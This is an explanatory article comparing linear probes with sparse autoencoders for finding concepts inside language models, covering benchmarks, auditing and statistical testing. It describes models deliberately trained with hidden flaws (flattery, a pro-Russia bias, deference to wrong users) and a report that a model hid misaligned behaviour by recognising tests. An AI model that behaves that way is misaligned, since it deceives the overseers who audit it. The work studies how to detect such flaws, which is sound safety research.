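# Discovering Unknown Concepts: The Case for Interpretability Methods Beyond Linear Probes

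## What does a linear probe need before it can find anything?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. It exists because engineers don't write modern networks by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, and the result may be a language model (a network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece) whose developers cannot say how it reached an answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for an explanation: people understand a network when they can use their knowledge of its workings to predict its behaviour or reach some other concrete goal.

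The linear probe is one of the field's simplest tools and takes relatively few resources to build. A researcher first picks a concept, say flattery, then trains a small classifier to detect it in the network's internal numbers. Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Unsupervised methods, the best known of which is the sparse autoencoder, need no chosen concept and produce a long list of candidates. They take more resources to build, and they have often performed worse than simpler methods in tests on concepts that researchers had already named. Their defenders reply that they are useful for suggesting concepts and behaviours that nobody had thought to look for. The dispute over that claim is largely about evidence, but it starts from a difference in what a person must supply before each kind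 of tool will run.

### Activations and concepts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. If the model detects that a user is angry or has made an arithmetic mistake, the activations should contain some trace of that, because the later layers compute only from them.

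A concept is a property that an input or a model's state may have, stated in ordinary words, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this reply praises the user." Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define it in much the same way in *Position*, and deliberately separate it from the numbers inside a network. Those numbers have values but no descriptions, so most of the work is matching the right description to the right numbers.

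Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little, because researchers have found that most neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers. This would work because only a few concepts are present at any one time. The idea that concepts are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues judge that its strong form, that every concept is a direction, fails for some models. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has better support, partly because linear probes work.

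### The probe and its arithmetic

A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on labelled activations to detect one named concept. Its formula is short:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list with one weight for each number in the activation, and b, the bias, is a single number. The product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps the total score s to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the concept is present.

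Suppose a probe for flattery has weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and bias −1, and the activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5). Multiplying each number by its weight, then adding the products and the bias, gives a score of 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7. The sigmoid function converts this score to an estimated probability of flattery of about 0.67. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. A real probe does the same sum with thousands of terms, which still takes very little computation compared with running the model.

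*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares linear probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images and a probe close to the output misclassified 31%, with the error falling almost steadily in between. The probes measured the network without affecting its training.

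A linear probe needs a labelled dataset from which to learn its weights. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes the usual method for a single concept. Researchers run every example in the dataset through the language model and save the activations from all the layers, since the concept might show up at any of them. They then fit a classifier to predict the label and test it on examples it has not seen. Building the dataset takes most of the work. The fitting is easy because, as Alain and Bengio point out, it is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

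A linear probe needs examples with and without the concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) takes its positive examples from prompts that evoke a concept and its negative examples from prompts that are similar in meaning but leave the concept out. Without such negative examples, a probe can learn to detect a topic or particular wording instead. The probes in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) learn from examples labeled 1 for sycophantic and 0 for not, where sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree excessively with its users or flatter them.

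Someone has to decide which examples get the label 1, and this takes more thought than it may seem to. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, wanted a direction for praise. They phrased the praise in many ways so that no single wording would identify it, and they included awkward cases such as "perfectly adequate", which sounds like praise but is neutral, and "terribly effective", which is praise despite its negative word. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average activation of the examples without praise from the average of those with it. This method, difference in means, has no weights to train, but it still needs both sets of labelled examples.

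A linear probe needs a named concept and labelled examples with and without it. Alain and Bengio expressed this requirement as a question with a blank: "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" The researcher fills in the blank before the work begins. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) counts this among the method's inherent limits. This requirement restricts probing to existing annotated datasets, often in English, and to properties that somebody already suspects are relevant. Sharkey and colleagues also conclude that probing can identify concepts people were already looking for but does not reveal unexpected ones.

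Researchers have loosened the requirement but not removed it. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Sharkey and colleagues describe, looks for an axis that separates statements from their negations without labels for which are true, but someone must still write the pairs. Belinkov mentions an isolated attempt by Michael, Botha and Tenney, who let clusters form while a classifier learned to predict a known property. Some clusters matched familiar categories, and others were new ones that common datasets do not annotate. This was a small discovery made with something close to a probe, which is a reason not to treat the line between the two families as absolute.

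A high probe score can also mislead, because the probe may have memorised its training words. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov describes, therefore also trained probes on random labels and subtracted the accuracy that memorisation alone could produce. Linear probes mostly did well on this test, but more complex probes did not. A harder problem is that an activation can contain information the model doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues deleted the directions their probes had found, and showed that the model did not always need a property that was easy to read. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats that warning but still ranks linear probing among the simplest and most widely used methods.

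### Sparse autoencoders and the naming of features

A sparse autoencoder does away with the labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set, and a feature is one unit of that network. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a score for every feature. The decoder takes the scores and tries to produce x again. The equations below are those of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who built theirs at OpenAI:

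z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc is a table with one row of weights per feature. Each row works much like a probe's weights, except that nobody has told it what to detect. b_pre is an offset. TopK keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and five features score 0.7, 3.1, 0.2, 1.9 and 0.4, only 3.1 and 1.9 are kept. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each in proportion to its score. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder tables to shrink the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. Instead of using TopK, earlier designs added a penalty on large scores to the loss, which took careful tuning.

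That loss has no term for concepts. As Peng and colleagues explain, the design assumes that a large body of text spans a great many concepts while any one sentence involves only a few. If so, a network limited to k features at a time does well to give each recurring concept its own feature. In practice, many features do match recognisable concepts, but the features also leave information out. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of its compute. The autoencoder's features will not include a concept represented in the part of the activations it fails to reconstruct.

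Training produces numbered features without names, and people, or more often language models, must then infer what each one means. This is the starting point of *SAGE* (2025), a system for the task. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated the naming in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a sample of 10 million tokens through the model under study and noted where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, 40 of the activating snippets, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and had it write a short description. One feature was active on "return", "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", and its label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with fresh snippets and had the model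 pick out the ones that should activate the feature. They estimated that naming a million features would cost $200.

A label from this process is a guess that depends on which snippets the labelling model is given. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples produces specific labels that miss much of what a feature responds to, while using examples from the whole range can produce labels too vague to be informative. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that it responds to every "stop" got a high score under an earlier scoring method. Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to treat such descriptions as hypotheses until a separate test confirms them, and criticize the field for often skipping that step.

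### Attribution graphs

Features show what is present in a model's state, and an attribution graph shows how those features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what a network's neurons compute from their input. The nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the leftover reconstruction errors. Each edge's value is the strength of the earlier node times the weight that links it to the later one. Since the full graph can have millions of edges, an algorithm prunes it, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. In one example, a small model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes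 the acronym with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features for saying the right first letter in the right position, and meet at a feature for saying "DAG". When the researchers altered features, the rest of the network generally changed as the graph predicted, with some deviations. The graphs leave out why the model moved information from one word to another, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly describes them as revealing a model's steps only partially.

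### The concept as input and the concept as output

Peng and colleagues distinguish the two families by whether the concept is an *input* or an *output*. When someone detects a concept or steers a model towards it, the concept is an input, because they know it beforehand. The concept is an output when someone asks which concepts a model represents while it does a sum, or which ones predict that readers will click on a headline. Hypothesis generation means producing candidate concepts or explanations in this way, to be tested separately later. An "unknown" concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, if the researcher doesn't yet know that it answers the question.

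The difference matters most to an auditor, a person or program that examines a model for unwanted behaviour. Auditors have black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs (for instance, asking it questions or writing the first words of its reply), and white-box tools, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which read or change its internals. To find out whether these tools work, researchers test them on model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any network that many researchers agree to study in depth, as biologists study the fruit fly.) In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in such models, including constant flattery of the user, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a habit of deferring to users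 who are wrong.

Suppose an auditor has one good probe, which detects flattery, and does not know which of these models they are testing. If it is the flatterer, the probe gives high scores and the audit is over in minutes. If it is the model with the Russian sympathies, the probe correctly gives low scores on everything, because the model does not flatter. Those scores do not reveal the sympathies or give the auditor any hint of what to look for next.

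The probe may do no better on the deferential model, even though flattery and deference are both called sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the direction for praise with the direction for agreeing with a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5, and found the two nearly at right angles at every layer (a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The pattern held across several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, the one in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted their behaviours. Moving an activation at right angles to a probe's weights does not change the probe's score, so a probe at right angles to the deference direction would miss deference however strong it was. For example, the three-number probe from earlier has weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.6), and the direction (1, 0, 2) is at right angles to them, because 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Moving the activation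 (2, −1, 0.5) ten steps in that direction, to (12, −1, 20.5), leaves the score at exactly 0.7.

How badly a probe misses a related flaw varies by model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions, each tested on the other kind. The tests use AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Every probe scored above 0.90 on its own kind. On the other kind, AUC fell by only 0.06 to 0.07 in Google's Gemma-3-12B, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. An auditor can't tell in advance which case applies to a new model.

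With a sparse autoencoder, the same auditor could run a batch of ordinary conversations through the model and read the names of the active features. One might concern Russian foreign policy, even though nobody in the conversations had mentioned it. The auditor could then question the model about sanctions or borders. But the list may contain thousands of names, some of them wrong, and the relevant feature may be missing. Sheshadri and colleagues, who studied automated auditors, concluded that checking a hypothesis is easy but "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of ...". Once the auditor has the right hypothesis, the concept has a name, and anyone can write positive and negative examples of it and train a probe.

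## Why are unsupervised methods said to be for discovery and probes for detection?

Early in 2025, researchers published three tests in which sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods. In all three, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Peng and colleagues replied that June that the tests had measured the wrong ability. They argued that sparse autoencoders may be worse than probes at acting on already named concepts but are good at finding new ones. How far that reply holds depends on how the tests worked and on exactly what lost.

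### Detection on 113 datasets

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether the features help with a practical task, training probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and kept the activation of each text's last token at one layer.

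The ordinary probes learned directly from those activations, using five methods that included logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier. For the SAE probes, the researchers passed each activation through a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on those alone. They had reason to expect this to work, because if a few features already match the concept, a classifier limited to those features is less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

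The comparison imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on labelled validation examples, and uses it on new data. With plentiful, balanced training data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score on new data. Adding options can lower the score because a method sometimes does best on the validation examples by luck.

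Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions, where a good set of features should help most. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight further datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature that was active on the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

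An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why. Bricken's group had taken each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text instead of reading only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from a weak baseline.

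### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested more concepts and added a test of steering. Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. The study sampled 500 concepts from the published names of features in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote example responses that contained it, and the supervised methods received 144 training examples. The detection test included deliberately difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense.

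For steering, another language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept appeared, whether the response followed the instruction, and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, some of the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
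|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |

The two SAE rows come from the same autoencoders. In the lower row, Wu and colleagues used the feature whose published name had supplied the concept, and detection scored 0.695. In the upper row, they used whichever feature best separated positive from negative training examples, and the score rose to 0.917. So the autoencoders usually did contain a decent detector, but it was often not the feature named for the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the automatic naming, which tends to describe particular words and miss broader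 ideas. The 0.917 should also be read with caution, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same texts.

In the steering column, a linear probe's direction did worse than an SAE feature, and both did far worse than telling the model what to write about. Picking the SAE feature with labelled data made detection much better but steering slightly worse. SAEs therefore lose to simple baselines at both detection and steering, but the winning baseline is different for each.

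### Harmful intent under changed conditions

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published the remaining test in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, even when the prompts changed. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words are in the dangerous instruction that follows. They then tested on other datasets, jailbreaks not used in training, and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

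The team expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to handle changed prompts better than an ordinary linear probe, which has thousands of weights and so more ways to pick up irrelevant patterns. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect on the changed prompts, with an AUC above 0.999. The classifiers built on a few features were also nearly perfect on prompts like those in training, but their performance dropped more when the prompts changed. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

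Part of the loss came from the autoencoder. The team trained one linear probe on the real activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The second probe's AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the changed data. The reconstructions had lost some of the information a probe needed to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. The team could not tell whether the features had failed to capture a concept the model has, or whether "harmful intent" is a mixture of many things that no small set of features should be expected to match.

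The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They cited their own result, the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, and a study in which autoencoder features did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model. These results are not entirely independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind test and the 113-dataset study, and their teammate Arthur Conmy co-wrote the study on removing knowledge. The AxBench group had no members in common with them, however, and reached a similar conclusion with different data.

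### Peng and colleagues' reply

The DeepMind team had already noted that sparse autoencoders might still help to generate hypotheses about text, and Wu and colleagues had remarked that supervised methods need their concepts in advance. Peng and colleagues built a general argument out of this. They sorted published results by whether the researcher knew the concept beforehand, and found the failures on one side and the successes on the other:

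| Job | Example | Concept known beforehand? | Result for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this the name of a basketball player? | Yes | Lost to simple baselines |
| Steering | Make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge | Yes | Lost to prompting and fine-tuning |
| Hypothesis generation | Which concepts predict how much engagement a headline gets? | No | Beat other ways of proposing hypotheses |
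| Explaining a model's output | Which concepts does a model represent after it writes the first line of a poem? | No | Suggested that the model plans its rhyme |

The pattern has an explanation, in their view, and the detection half of it is about information. Because a sparse autoencoder works only from the activation, its features and its reconstruction cannot contain anything about the text that the activation did not contain already, and usually they contain less. Whatever a classifier could work out from the features, some classifier could in principle work out from the activation. (For steering they give a different reason, which is that developers train language models to follow instructions, so a prompt naming the concept is hard to beat.)

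The information argument limits the best possible performance, but it doesn't determine which method does better in practice. Real probes are simple and learn from limited data, so rearranging the same information into a more convenient form can help them. Coordinates and a street address may identify the same house, but a person with ten minutes to sort houses by neighbourhood will do better with the addresses. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped features would help in this way, but in their scarce-data experiments, features did not help on most tasks. DeepMind's experiments with reconstruction probes also showed that the information lost in reconstruction can matter.

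Peng and colleagues argue that a dictionary, meaning the full set of features, is useful for discovery because it gives a researcher a list of concepts to search. To explain why some headlines attract more readers, for example, a researcher can keep the features whose activity predicts engagement and read their names. The list is short enough to go through and detailed enough to be informative. Peng and colleagues stress how specific the features can be. In the poem example, a feature for rabbits was already active before the model began the line that ended in "rabbit". A feature for animals in general would have been much weaker evidence that the model was planning that word.

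They add that discovery can tolerate mistakes that detection cannot. Suppose a feature named "surprise" predicts engagement, but it misses many surprising headlines and responds to a few dull ones. These errors make it a faulty detector of surprise, but its name can still suggest the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more engagement. A researcher can test this without the feature's activations, by having people or a language model mark which headlines are surprising and checking whether those headlines got more engagement. If the name was wrong, the hypothesis fails the test and the researcher drops it.

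That check works only on candidates the dictionary produces. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, nobody will propose the concept, and no later test will reveal that it is missing. This is a minor drawback for a social scientist who wants some good hypotheses about headlines, but it could cause an auditor to miss a model's dangerous goal.

### The milder wording of 2026

Peng and colleagues softened their argument between the original paper of June 2025 and the version published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The original title recommended using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, "Not to Act on Known Concepts". The new title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, drops the second part, and the abstract now describes the tools as "especially powerful" for discovery "even if" they may be less effective elsewhere. Peng and colleagues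 also write that they do not mean to rule out good results on known concepts, and they point to several, including cases where features look attractive on cost.

The paper has a new footnote with the definition of an "unknown" concept given earlier, and a section on opposing views. Some might argue that the most important problems, such as steering a model away from bad behaviour, involve known concepts, so being good at discovery is a poor reason to invest more in the tool. Others might think the distinction between known and unknown concepts is used to explain too much. Peng and colleagues accept that features could prove useful for both kinds of concept.

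### Were the successes real wins?

The failures and successes in the table rest on different kinds of evidence. The failures come from direct comparisons with other methods. Of the two successes that Peng and colleagues describe in detail, only hypothesis generation was tested that way. Movva, one of the five people behind the position paper, led that study, which compared features with prompting a language model, with older statistical methods that group words into topics, and with the same procedure without the autoencoder. The features produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. The baselines are reasonable, but the people who built the method also chose them. An independent comparison would be useful, because the win rate of SAE probes fell by more than half once they were compared with a better baseline.

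The work on poems did not compare its method with any other. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the planning features, then altered them to confirm that they affected the rhyme. This is good evidence that the model plans, but it does not show whether a method needing fewer resources would have led someone to the same idea.

The argument from lists has a similar gap. Probes are the wrong tool for discovery because they cannot produce candidates, but features may not be the right tool either, since other methods can also produce candidates. For example, a researcher can ask a language model to read a thousand headlines and suggest what the popular ones have in common. Showing that features are worth the effort for discovery requires comparing them with methods like this one, because beating a probe at a task it cannot do proves little.

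### What a loss at detection implies

Discovery and detection are partly separate abilities. If they were entirely separate, the 2025 tests would be irrelevant to the case for features. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of the texts that contain a concept and on 1% of those that don't. It is a poor detector. If it is simply on or off, its AUC is 0.645, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates. But if half of the texts contain the concept, about 97% of the texts on which the feature is active (30 of every 31) contain it. A person who reads those texts would probably guess the concept and could then train a good probe for it.

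The clue weakens when the concept is rare. If only one text in a hundred contains it, about 77% of the texts that activate the same feature are false alarms. A naming model might then give the feature a wrong or vague description. Researchers usually look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which may include fewer false alarms, but the problem is greatest for the rare behaviours that auditors care most about.

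The tests also exposed faults that would directly hurt discovery. The most telling is in AxBench, where choosing features with labelled data instead of by name raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. In discovery there is no labelled data, and the name is what the method is supposed to provide. Someone who trusts a wrong name may look for the wrong concept while the right feature is listed under another description.

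The "living room" feature has a related fault. Its name, "mentions of living rooms", would lead a reader to think it is the model's representation of living rooms, but it covers only English mentions. At DeepMind, no single feature detected harmful intent as well as a linear probe did, although the information was plainly present in the activations. If nobody had thought of harmful intent beforehand, a person reading through the features might have seen fragments of it, such as violence or role play, and would have had to put them together.

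So poor performance at detection predicts some failures at discovery, mainly where the dictionary lacks the concept or names it badly. It is a weaker predictor where the feature is only incomplete. The tests were not designed to distinguish these cases. Kantamneni and colleagues describe probing as a proxy for usefulness, and point out that even a perfect list of a model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues came to have a similar doubt about their own test. If they are right, the poor scores are weaker evidence about the quality of the features than they first seemed.

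### Features that did well on known concepts

Some results on the other side of Peng and colleagues' table also don't fit it. The best known comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system for finding personal information, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, in messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons the developers could not train on real messages, so they trained on messages written by a language model and then tested on real ones in English and Japanese.

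The system runs each message through a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and classifies every token from that model's activations. The team compared classifiers that use the raw activations with classifiers that use sparse autoencoder features, trying both logistic regression and more flexible methods for each. The feature-based version found more of the personal information and lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real messages. Rakuten deployed it, and Goodfire believes this is the first time a company has used sparse autoencoders in this way to guard a language model product.

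Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped for this result but did not get it. Goodfire offers several possible reasons. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests. The autoencoder was smaller relative to the model, which may have kept it from splitting concepts into narrow fragments. The task was to label individual tokens instead of whole texts, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The feature-based version did not do better on English data alone, so language may explain much of the result.

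Goodfire sells its skill with these methods and was reporting on its own work for a customer, so it had a commercial reason to present them well. But it also reported that a considerably smaller language model, which the team had fine-tuned for the task without interpretability, matched the feature-based version when a detection had to cover the personal information exactly and beat it when a partial match counted. Goodfire still argues for features because, once the model that supplies them is running, a company can add further detectors at little cost. That argument applies to classifiers on activations in general and only partly supports sparse autoencoders.

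Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAE features steer models well if the researcher selects the right ones, and proposed a score for predicting which features will change a model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used that score in *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how closely each feature's activity matched each tag, kept the 50 best matches, and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. The original SAE features in AxBench had scored roughly a quarter as much as LoRA fine-tuning. On several of the sites, the newly selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

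Some of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than the old ones, and keeping only the best matches favours topics that the autoencoder captured well. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the intended concept appeared in the output, the gap between features and prompting had mostly closed. Removing the score from Arad and colleagues made only a modest difference. Matching features to human-written labels helped most, which agrees with the AxBench finding that the automatic names were a weak point.

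Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. On that view, unsupervised methods and probes differ mainly in when the concept is labelled. Their method labels features using a tagged dataset, so, as with a probe, somebody must already have named the concept. Their work is evidence against the claim that features are bad at acting on known concepts, but it doesn't directly support the claim that features discover unknown ones. The method may still help check the names given to discovered features. If turning up a feature makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the name "baseball" that doesn't depend on the texts used to choose it.

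### The narrower claim

Nanda separates three hopes that researchers originally had for sparse autoencoders: that they would find concepts nobody had thought of, that each feature would represent its concept crisply, and that together the features would break an activation down completely. The probing tests bear on crispness and completeness, where the results were poor. Nanda still finds the hope of discovery promising, but thinks that alone it is a weaker claim than the one that drew so many researchers to the method. He leans towards making discovery a central focus of the field, though he sees good arguments against it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, sees most of the value instead in overseeing what a model is computing when no labelled data isolates the concept.

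The weaker claim, that unsupervised methods are useful for suggesting concepts, is also the hardest to refute. The claim that a decomposition is complete is false if anything important is missing, and the claim that its features are crisp is false if one of them tracks its concept only in English. To refute the weaker claim, a critic would have to show that the suggestions are no better than those a researcher could get more easily, which is much harder.

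Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later called sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommended building a dataset as soon as there is a clear thing to study. Its example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. By then they knew which concept they were after, and of the methods they tried, including sparse autoencoder features, a steering direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best.

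Google DeepMind also advises researchers to start any problem with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, or reading a model's chain of thought, and to use more complicated ones only when those fail. Prompting and reading the chain of thought don't require choosing a concept in advance, so they can suggest hypotheses as well as test them. On this advice, sparse autoencoders have to outperform them at discovery too.

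## What have unsupervised features revealed that nobody had labelled?

Discovery with a dictionary has two steps, searching through the features and testing the names that the search produces. The test must use evidence that the search did not, because a search through thousands of features will almost always find something.

### How many hits come from chance

Suppose a researcher tests each feature in a dictionary of 16,384, a common size, for a link with some outcome. The usual measure is the p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there is really none. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so about 819 features (0.05 × 16,384) will pass even if none has any link to the outcome. A language model will write a name for each, and some of the names will sound like real findings.

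Even when some links are real, most of the list is wrong. If 100 features truly predict the outcome and the test detects 80 of them, the other 16,284 produce about 814 false hits, so about 91% of the list is false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false hit at or below 5%. The stricter cut-off also misses weak but real links. To pass, a link must be at least about 4.7 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

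A researcher can also split the data, search one part, and test only a shortlist on the rest. For a shortlist of 20, the cut-off is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so a result must be about 3.0 standard errors from zero to pass. The correction can ignore the thousands of rejected features because the test data had no influence on the shortlist. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead combines large-scale hypothesis generation with formal tests for large numbers of hypotheses. Its sparse autoencoder learned its features from an outside body of text, so the list of candidates was complete before anyone looked at the data under study.

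### Headlines, speeches and reviews

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome in three collections: headlines with their click rates, speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007 with the speaker's party, and restaurant reviews with their star ratings. The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks between two such headlines comes from the wording or from chance, not from the article.

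Movva and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, each of which represents a whole text as a list of 1,536 numbers. It only had to cover the texts being studied, so it could be small, with 288 features for headlines and 4,096 for speeches. To choose among the features, they fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the outcome from all the features but penalises large weights, so that most weights become exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty until only 20 features had nonzero weights. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then read ten texts that activated a feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and named the difference.

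A smaller language model read held-out texts and marked which ones contained each named concept. Movva and colleagues put the marks for all 20 concepts into one regression and counted the concepts that still predicted the outcome at a p-value below 0.0025. A concept that merely repeats another is unlikely to be counted.

They compared their method with three others. BERTopic groups texts into topics. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 concepts per collection, and these are the numbers that passed the test:

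| Method | Headlines | Speeches | Reviews | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |

The lead is largest on headlines and smallest on reviews, where HypoGeniC's concepts together even predicted the ratings slightly better. Movva and colleagues object that HypoGeniC's strongest concepts, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, more or less restate the rating, whereas their own include mentions of food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

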